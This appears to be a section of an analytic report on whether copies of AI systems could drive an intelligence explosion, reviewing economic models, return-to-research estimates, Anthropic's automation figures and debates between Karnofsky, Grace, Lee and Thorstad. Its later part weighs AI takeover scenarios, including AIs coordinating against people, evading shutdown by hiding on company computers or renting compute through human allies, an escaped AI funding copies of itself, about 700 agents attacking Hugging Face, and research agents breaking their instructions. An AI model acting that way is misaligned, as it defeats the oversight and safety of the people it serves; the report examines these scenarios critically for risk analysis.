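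### More researchers and the same chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. If the number of researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't, the effect depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more compute per researcher.

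Let L be research labour and K the compute available for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. If they have equal weight, their combined research effort is

effort = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

For σ = 1, where this formula breaks down, the effort is √(KL). The table keeps K at 1 and increases only the labour.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times the effort | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
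| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 times | 1,000 times | About 250,000 times |

When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and the fixed input caps output. At σ = 0.5, the thousand researchers have plenty of ideas but wait for the same chips, so they can never get more than twice as much done. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the extra researchers need fewer or smaller experiments, perhaps because they spot a faulty design before anyone runs it.

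Duplicated work also reduces the figures in the table. If λ is 0.75, the 266 falls to about 66 and the 2 to about 1.7. Running the copies also takes chips that their owner could otherwise have used for experiments.

### Two estimates from the same data

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. Comparing the two changes gives a σ of about 2.6, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

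But the models also grew. Results from tests on a small model may not hold for a large one, so researchers may need experiments near the size of the best current models. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of such experiments instead of raw compute. The cost of each experiment rose even faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not help unless the number of large experiments also grows.

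Whitfill and Wu conclude that software progress on a fixed stock of chips could run away if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, a runaway would require software to improve at an accelerating rate even with a constant number of human researchers, a condition they find fairly implausible.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The first estimate depends on how the price of compute is calculated. A different method lowered it from 2.6 to 0.89, which is below the dividing line.

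### Whether research pays for more research

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve, and several co-authors focus on a different number, the return to research, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is 1.2, each doubling of research makes the software 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many copies. The next doubling requires twice as much research, which the larger number of copies can finish in less time. If the return is 0.8, the number of copies grows only 1.7 times, and progress slows down.

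In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects the published estimates of the return and adds his own. Daniel Eth and Davidson put it between 1 and 4. The other published estimates come from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and from Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Kind of software | Estimated by | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
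| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Studies disagree partly because they examine different software and partly because efficiency is hard to measure. For training language models, published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from about 1.5-fold at small scale to tenfold when they include every stage of development.

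A return above 1 produces acceleration only if the extra copies can make progress without extra experiments, which is also why these figures look more favourable to a runaway than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Staff and chips at AI companies have both roughly tripled each year recently, so the companies' progress reflects growth in both, while the argument from copying adds only labour.

In 2026, Davidson and other co-authors relaxed the assumption that the supply of chips is fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more money, which buys more chips and data, which produce better AI. Several feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain themselves can do so together, though the ones that run through the economy are slower.

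### Eighteen-year-olds and Alec Radford

Tadepalli has a more basic objection, which is that most of these calculations add all research labour into a single total, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The usual formula implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. A further problem for this report is that the formula assumes step 5 of the copying argument.

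He proposes a model in which research consists of many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and only people can do the rest. Efficiency is how much work the copies get out of the chips, and capability is the share α. In this report's terms, efficiency raises the quantity of work and capability is task range. Even with an unlimited number of copies, research can't exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers achieved alone. Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. If no task can replace any other (σ = 0), the limit is ten times the old output, which the researchers reach by all moving to the remaining 10 percent of tasks. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times.

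In this model, therefore, neither copying alone nor a wider range of tasks alone can produce a runaway. If AI learns to do more tasks while the amount of AI labour stays the same, there is less labour for each task. A runaway requires both the amount of labour and the range of tasks to grow fast enough, and he tests this with a separate return for each.

His estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. These figures give a return on capability of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

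Tadepalli then drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times. In 49 percent of the draws, both returns were above 1. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of a runaway, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws.

This result assumes that only length makes a research task hard. If the copies lack an ability that doesn't come with handling longer tasks, such as judging which questions are worth asking, the model's estimate of the return on capability is too high. The model also leaves out the compute used for experiments and training, so a shortage of compute for either would make a runaway less likely than the calculation suggests.

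### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes premise 4. He is willing to suppose that AI reaches about human level, but he doubts that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence. Fast growth in the past isn't enough. For example, world population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would reach infinity in 2026.

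His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't make the remaining ideas easier to find. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

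A single obstacle, such as a slow part of an algorithm or the time it takes to build a factory, can also hold up the whole process. Physical limits will rule out some ways to improve, as they have begun to do for smaller transistors. Faster hardware has not brought proportional gains in performance. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvements in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

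Thorstad then argues that the best-known defences of an intelligence explosion don't overcome these problems. Chalmers assumed that more intelligence always brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who differed only a little from an average person, designed the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single example from the start of computing can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been as intelligent as he was without being able to design a computer. Bostrom's model assumes that a roughly constant effort has kept doubling the power of computers, but the research effort behind each doubling of chip density rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

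### Replies to Thorstad

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, drew the opposite lesson from the history of chips in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that ideas did become harder to find, but each doubling of research effort still brought several doublings of computing performance. Thorstad's own figures support this. An eighteenfold increase in effort is about four doublings. Chip density doubled every two years or so, or about 21 times over the same 43 years. Each doubling of effort therefore brought around five doublings of density, far more than the one needed for a self-sustaining process.

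Shulman's argument answers the point about ideas well, because research productivity can fall steadily while the returns remain high enough. It answers the point about performance less well, since a chip with twice the transistors allows more copies to run but doesn't make an AI twice as intelligent. The argument therefore supports rapid growth in the quantity of research labour, but Thorstad's doubts about the range of tasks remain. New chips also require new factories, which take time to build even with more researchers.

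MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a feedback loop can die out. For example, the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox developing the next photocopier, but this did not lead to explosive improvement in photocopiers. They think AI software may be different, because in the fields that people have measured, doubling research effort has generally more than doubled efficiency. They put the chance of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

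They also expect a lot of room for improvement, since they estimate that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people. Efficiency could therefore double about 17 times before AI matched the brain. But the estimate compares a human lifetime of learning with the training of a future model that they assume would be as capable as a person.

Their best reply is that AI could transform research without a self-sustaining loop. In their conservative scenario, which has no such loop, AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches the human total, because chips and software keep improving, though at a slower pace. That is a ten-millionfold increase, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. Thorstad's arguments against endless acceleration hardly affect this scenario. He himself says that diminishing returns may not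 be a severe threat to research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge.

### Who leads the research at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 percent in February. According to Tadepalli, the company calculated these figures by sorting its work into 378 categories, weighting them by the time staff spend on each, and rating how far each was automated. Anthropic rated the categories with its own models and has published only totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

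A jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months is good evidence for premise 1, if the ratings are roughly right. It is much weaker evidence of faster progress. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, which roughly fits Tadepalli's formula. Under that formula, unlimited copies of an AI that could do 26 percent of the tasks would make research at most 1.35 times as fast if no task can replace another, and at most 2.2 times as fast at his preferred σ. The comparison is rough because Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead.

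Other company figures look more dramatic. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that staff in one survey felt about four times as productive with Claude. But merging more code doesn't necessarily mean making more discoveries. People also judge their own productivity poorly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

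### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents independently of the companies. They took research questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. The agents worked in general-purpose software and wrote up their results as papers. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then reviewed the agents' papers.

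The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Kirgis and colleagues went through everything the agents had done and found that they sometimes broke their instructions and kept failing in the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers may have favoured their own approach. Conferences also reject many papers written by humans. Still, the result fits the common view that current AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing or whether a result holds up. More copies would not easily fix this, because open-ended research has no test suite to pick out the good papers.

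### Nine percent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues used data like these to estimate whether AI progress has begun to sustain itself, meaning that it would accelerate without more people or chips. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The test multiplies three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency growth

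Progress sustains itself if the product is above 1. The return to research is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly triple each year, and the last number is about 6.5. Each extra index point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Claude gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over that time, their productivity rose about 9 percent per point. If their productivity only doubled, it rose about 4 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

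The conclusion depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, which is the least certain number. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so the self-reported 9 percent would already be enough, although 4 percent would not. Tadepalli likewise found that the rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty than all his other inputs combined. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much compute they use to train their models.

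A loop that passes the threshold may later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, which could cause a spurt of growth followed by a slowdown. As in Amdahl's law, the parts that AI doesn't help with would eventually limit the total gain. Some improvements also need larger training runs to be useful, so a fixed stock of chips would eventually limit them too.

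The loop could also rely on only a narrow set of skills. To improve its successor's software, an AI has to be good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked. It doesn't have to get better at work whose results are slow or hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress is more likely in these narrow skills than in all skills in the near term. In that case, each generation of the contract program might cost much less to train than the last but still miss the same indemnity clause.

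## From more cognitive work to power over events

Suppose a later generation of the contract program does catch the indemnity clause, and its copies can review every contract in the world without a mistake. Someone buying a company still has to raise the money and get the owners to agree to sell, and a competition authority may still block the sale. The last step in the argument is that a very large amount of skilled work would have large effects in the world, and this step is much stronger for some outcomes than for others. Four questions help to distinguish these outcomes.

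1. Does the task have a ceiling, or could someone do it far better than the best people do today?
2. What does the outcome need besides thought, such as materials, experiments, permission or trust?
3. Is the outcome predictable enough for more thought to help?
4. Who opposes it, and with what AI of their own?

### Tasks that leave no room for improvement

Anyone who learns a few rules can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child who knows them. But programs now play Go much better than people ever have. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) lists everyday tasks that resemble tic-tac-toe, such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number. People already get most of the possible value from these tasks, though a machine might do them faster or more cheaply.

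Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that forks are already about 95 percent as good as they can be. If so, a million copies of the best fork designer could make forks only about 5 percent better. She expects much more room for improvement in tasks where people are limited by how long they have to think, or where they use clumsy methods, as they did for arithmetic before calculators.

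There is no obvious limit to how useful skill can be in a contest, because a player can always gain by getting a little further ahead of the opponent. But if both sides improve equally, neither gains anything. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers, with trials turning out much as before.

How much room a task leaves for improvement also depends on how we describe it. Once reviewers catch nearly every fault in a contract, extra copies of the AI add little to the review, but they have far more room to help with the client's goal of making a profitable purchase. AI Impacts knows of no careful accounting of how much room there is across most tasks. Grace guesses that there is a lot, but doesn't think it is obvious.

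### Experiments, factories and permission

A farmer who hires more workers without getting more land gains less from each new one, because land becomes scarce. Dario Amodei applies this idea to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the earlier essay in which he defines powerful AI. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much additional intelligence helps when progress is limited by other things, such as data, the speed of the physical world, and human laws and habits. He still expects a great deal, because he thinks AI would find ways around many of these limits. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is roughly a tenfold acceleration from a much larger increase in the amount of thinking.

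The journalist Timothy Lee is more doubtful. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI, he points out that Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light bulb filament. If one laboratory tested one material a day, the tests would take almost four and a half years, and thinking faster between them would hardly shorten that. But a better theory of filaments might rule out all but 50 materials in advance, and the laboratory would then finish in under two months. More thought can therefore replace some experiments, but not all of them.

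Lee raised this problem with Nick Bostrom, who has suggested that a superintelligence might design tiny machines and use them to take over the world. Bostrom answered that a cleverer designer could choose structures that work even if some measurements are slightly off, much as Lego bricks click into place. This is a good reply where people already understand the parts well. But Lego's designers can skip the measuring only because somebody has already measured the bricks, and nobody has taken such measurements for most of the machines Bostrom has in mind.

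To explore how far existing knowledge can take an AI, Genewein and colleagues imagine training a current model on the usual amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and electromagnetism. Nobody has tested this. A model that could run its own experiments might get much further, but only at the pace of laboratory science.

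Even AI's cognitive work depends on building physical infrastructure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that power, cooling, networks and data-centre buildings may run short well before computing reaches any fundamental limit. In one of its scenarios, the world has twice the computing capacity that human-level AI needs when such AI arrives. Physical capacity then becomes the limit before AI reaches superintelligence, and this delays superintelligence. The figures are assumptions chosen to illustrate the effect.

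Permission and trust are harder to quantify. Grace argues that employers may prefer a person, with or without simpler software, when they can't check what an AI is trying to do. Governments could also ban AI from courtrooms or hospitals unless people supervise it adequately. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, doubt that such rules would hold back growth for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be so large. They cite England, which tried to keep its industrial methods to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both out of the country, and by the 1840s the government had given up. However, a country can more easily enforce a rule against AI lawyers in its own courts than England could stop foreigners from using machines they wanted.

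### How much of the extra work reaches users

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's main argument is that adoption is slow. They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the slow changes in how people and organisations work. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. On this view, if the number of capable copies increased suddenly, their effects would grow much more slowly.

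One reply is that an AI able to do a remote worker's whole job would require less reorganisation than the electric motor did, since companies already know how to employ remote workers. New companies could also build themselves around AI from the start. This reply is weaker for hospitals, courts and power grids, where new organisations can't simply start competing with existing ones.

Measurements from software development show a large gap between work and results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. At the highest figure for activity, each release took about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. In a study by He and colleagues, pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposal to change shared code, so this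 figure also measures work, not how much users benefited.

Each later stage probably has its own limits. Someone has to review the code and decide what to release, and users have limited time to try new programs. But releases may also have become larger or better, and download counts exclude software that companies write for themselves.

These figures are weak evidence about what a coordinated population of AIs could do. In most firms, people choose the tasks, check the results and decide what to ship, so the measurements include human delays. A coordinated population could check its own code, though it would tend to miss mistakes its members share, and it wouldn't need customers for programs it wrote for its own use. It could also put all its effort into one aim, while the developers in these studies worked on many unrelated products. But it would still have to test its software in the world,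 and if it acted against people's wishes, it would get much less help from them than a firm does from its staff and customers.

### Whether more workers make people richer

Economic growth is another test of what a larger workforce can do. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" if world output rises to more than 130 percent of its previous peak within a year. Investment can produce more machines and buildings but not, for the most part, more workers. AI that could replace human workers would change that, and the consequences can be large even without any new technology. In their simplest model,

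output = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers, human or AI, and K is the stock of other capital. The economy invests a share s of its output, partly in AI workers that cost c dollars each and partly in other capital. With figures for the American economy, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The table shows the share of output that the economy would have to invest at different costs.

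| Cost of one AI worker | Share of output invested |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $115,000 | 83% |
| $150,000 | 100% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 estimate assumes that an AI needs as much computation as their best guess for the human brain. At that cost, explosive growth looks possible, because Western countries have often saved about a fifth of their output. If the brain does ten times as much computation, as some have estimated, the cost rises to $150,000 and explosive growth would leave people nothing to consume. The $115,000 estimate adds a robot at the price of an industrial welding machine, about $100,000. The need for robots to do physical work could therefore rule out explosive growth in this model at today's prices, even if computation were cheap. The cost of computation would fall tenfold in about eight years at the rate they cite for hardware, but they consider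 the future price of robots hard to predict.

They also discuss an objection that applies directly to copying. If ten million people move to a country, they need homes, food and lawyers, so the economy can grow while income per person stays the same. Economists call this growth on the extensive margin, and they call growth in output per person growth on the intensive margin. If copies of an AI do the work but consume nothing that counts as output, the existing human population has to use all the extra output, so each person has to consume more. A fixed number of companies, for example, would have little use for a hundred times as many contract reviews.

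Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth much harder if AI didn't also speed up research. They answer that much could still improve without new technology. If everyone in a country lived as its wealthiest residents do, its output would be orders of magnitude larger, even with only the kinds of goods that already exist. Land and energy would be no scarcer than if the same growth came from a larger population. The answer is convincing for roomy houses, travel and personal care, which most people would like more of. It is less convincing for goods that are valuable because few people can have them, such as a house on a particular bay. Many of the other goods also need builders, nurses or robots, and contract reviewers can't do that work.

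Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could grow about a hundredfold before using up the Earth's land and energy, even if efficiency never improved. At 30 percent a year, that would take less than 18 years. Building machines that fast would also be new. China sustained growth of around 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent in single years, half the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. They think the gains could still be very large even if tasks that only people can do limited them, as scarce chips limit research in the earlier example.

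### Forecasts and physical limits

More thought also helps less when small errors in what people know grow quickly. Suppose an error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would then extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Once forecasters had a good model, thinking more about the same measurements would add very little. Grace therefore doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

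Lee thinks chess has misled people about this. Chess players see the whole board and know exactly what each move will do, whereas generals and company founders have to act on incomplete information and learn from what goes wrong. A reader of Understanding AI objected that a program also plays the video game StarCraft better than almost all humans, even though the game hides much of what an opponent does. The objection is fair about hidden information, but StarCraft, like Go, allows almost unlimited practice, and nobody has a simulator of a war or a national economy accurate enough for that kind of practice.

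Good forecasts aren't always necessary, however. A driver can't predict where every car will be tomorrow, but she can drive safely by watching the road and reacting. Copies that respond within seconds could control many situations they can't predict an hour ahead. But their speed wouldn't help with an action they can take only once, or one whose results appear years later, such as approving a drug with slow side effects.

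Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any intelligence, however advanced. Besides real time and complexity theory, which came up earlier, the limits include the following.

| Source of the limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light, erasing information without using energy, unlimited information in a finite space |
| Handling matter | Making every arrangement of atoms that logic allows, or making anything instantly |
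| Observation | Complete and perfectly exact knowledge of the state of the world |
| Logic | A program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

They point out that these limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. None of the limits requires human cells to wear out after eighty years, so the prospects for a cure depend on biology.

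The physical limits on computation are also very far away. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physics would allow about 10⁴⁰ operations a year on Earth. If a brain uses 10²³ operations a year, that is enough for 10¹⁷ simulated workers, more than ten million times the present human population. Anyone who argues that physics will stop AI from becoming extremely capable therefore has to explain why it would stop AI at a level that matters to us. Shortages of chips, power lines or skilled builders would limit AI much sooner.

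### Karnofsky's case for numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in a Cold Takes essay that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity through their numbers and resources. He defines "defeat" as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside whether AIs would want to do this and asks what would happen if they tried.

The several hundred million AI copies Karnofsky imagines would outnumber the active and reserve members of the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one. He thinks each might be as skilled as a well-paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader. They could earn money, rent more computers and run more copies, until their economy rivalled the human one. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people even though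 they couldn't touch anything on Earth, because they could recruit allies here and operate machines remotely.

The argument, written in 2022, rests on three assumptions. The first is that the AIs work together against people. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 make large-scale coordination more plausible than it was then. But attacking one company is a far smaller project than defeating humanity, and the attack doesn't show that the agents shared any lasting aim.

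The second assumption is that AIs will have access to resources. Karnofsky expects people to build enormous numbers of AIs and let them help run companies, vehicles and perhaps weapons, because doing so will be profitable. The AIs would then gain most of their power without fighting for it.

The third is security from shutdown. People could switch off the computers if they saw an attack coming, which he agrees would make the AIs' task harder. He thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way around this, for instance by hiding its activity on a company's computers or by having human allies rent property for it. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, and he compares the situation to civil wars, which can break out quickly after long unrest. Restricting the number of AIs might not be enough either. If computing power is easy to rent, a single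 escaped AI could pay for copies of itself, though this would require much more skill from one copy.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step in a story like this needs its own evidence. For example, showing that AIs could cause severe disruption doesn't show that people would fail to stop it or recover from it. They add that human extinction would need further explanation, because people live in many places and can adapt after a disaster. Karnofsky's conclusion covers more than extinction, since he would also count a population confined by AIs as defeated.

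### Why Grace's objection partly supports him

Grace argues that people don't owe their power mainly to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from other people's discoveries and from banks, trade and communications that let millions of strangers cooperate. She also notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people on it, contributing.

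This objection is strong against the idea that one machine slightly cleverer than a person could soon take over the world, but much weaker against a population of copies. If humans are powerful because of their large numbers, shared knowledge and good coordination, then copying supplies a good part of what one clever machine lacks. Grace accepts much of this. She guesses that AIs will be better than people at coordinating and at learning from what humanity has written down. She thinks that AIs which together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but that AIs as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. So the disagreement is largely about where a real population would fall between those extremes.

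A hundred thousand copies of a brilliant physicist would have matched the Manhattan Project's head count, but they would have produced only calculations, not a bomb. Most of the project's workers built and ran plants for producing uranium and plutonium.

Grace's point about access is harder for Karnofsky to answer. A person's power depends on being a citizen, having a job, owning property and having other people listen. AIs may have none of these, and when they do valuable work, the payment goes to their owners. She also cites evidence that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which suggests that intelligence doesn't easily overcome other disadvantages. But that comparison is between individuals who differ modestly, so it is weak evidence about a group a million times larger than its rivals.

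Karnofsky answers that people will give AIs access because they benefit from doing so. Anthropic already gives 30,000 internal agents access to its own research, although software checks every action they take. But supervised access of this kind first increases the owner's power. A company or government that directs a hundred million obedient copies could gain a great deal of power over events, even if the copies had none of their own.

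### When the other side has copies too

Lee expects power to stay dispersed because useful knowledge is dispersed. Rocket companies know about rockets and chipmakers know about chips, and much of what they know is in private records or people's heads. He writes in Understanding AI that armies and weapons makers are unlikely to share their knowledge with a rogue AI trying to build a robot army. He expects many AIs with different strengths, in an economy fairly similar to today's.

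Lee's argument holds only if the AIs stay loyal to their employers or separate from each other, and Karnofsky assumes the opposite. The rocket company and the army may both use copies of the same model and show them private files to get useful work out of them. If those copies pooled what they knew, the knowledge would no longer be dispersed.

Grace makes a related comparison with corporations, which pursue goals, seek power and achieve things that no individual could, but haven't taken over the world. One explanation is that the people who work in them can refuse to go along with a harmful plan. A corporation staffed entirely by AI copies would lack that check. Another explanation is that corporations compete with one another and governments regulate them, and those checks could still apply.

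Karnofsky doesn't think a balance of power would help if AIs in general sided with one another against people. But suppose a hundred million copies are running and only one in a hundred turns against people. Those million copies would be outnumbered 99 to 1 by others that could help find and stop them. The defenders might still lose if attacking is much easier than defending, since an attacker needs only one weak point and a defender has to protect them all.

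Copies of one model don't turn independently, however, because a fault in training that affects one copy may affect nearly all of them, just as they all overlook the same clause. The defenders could then lose most of their 99 million helpers when they needed them. Using models from several developers would make this less likely, though models trained on similar data with similar methods may have similar faults.
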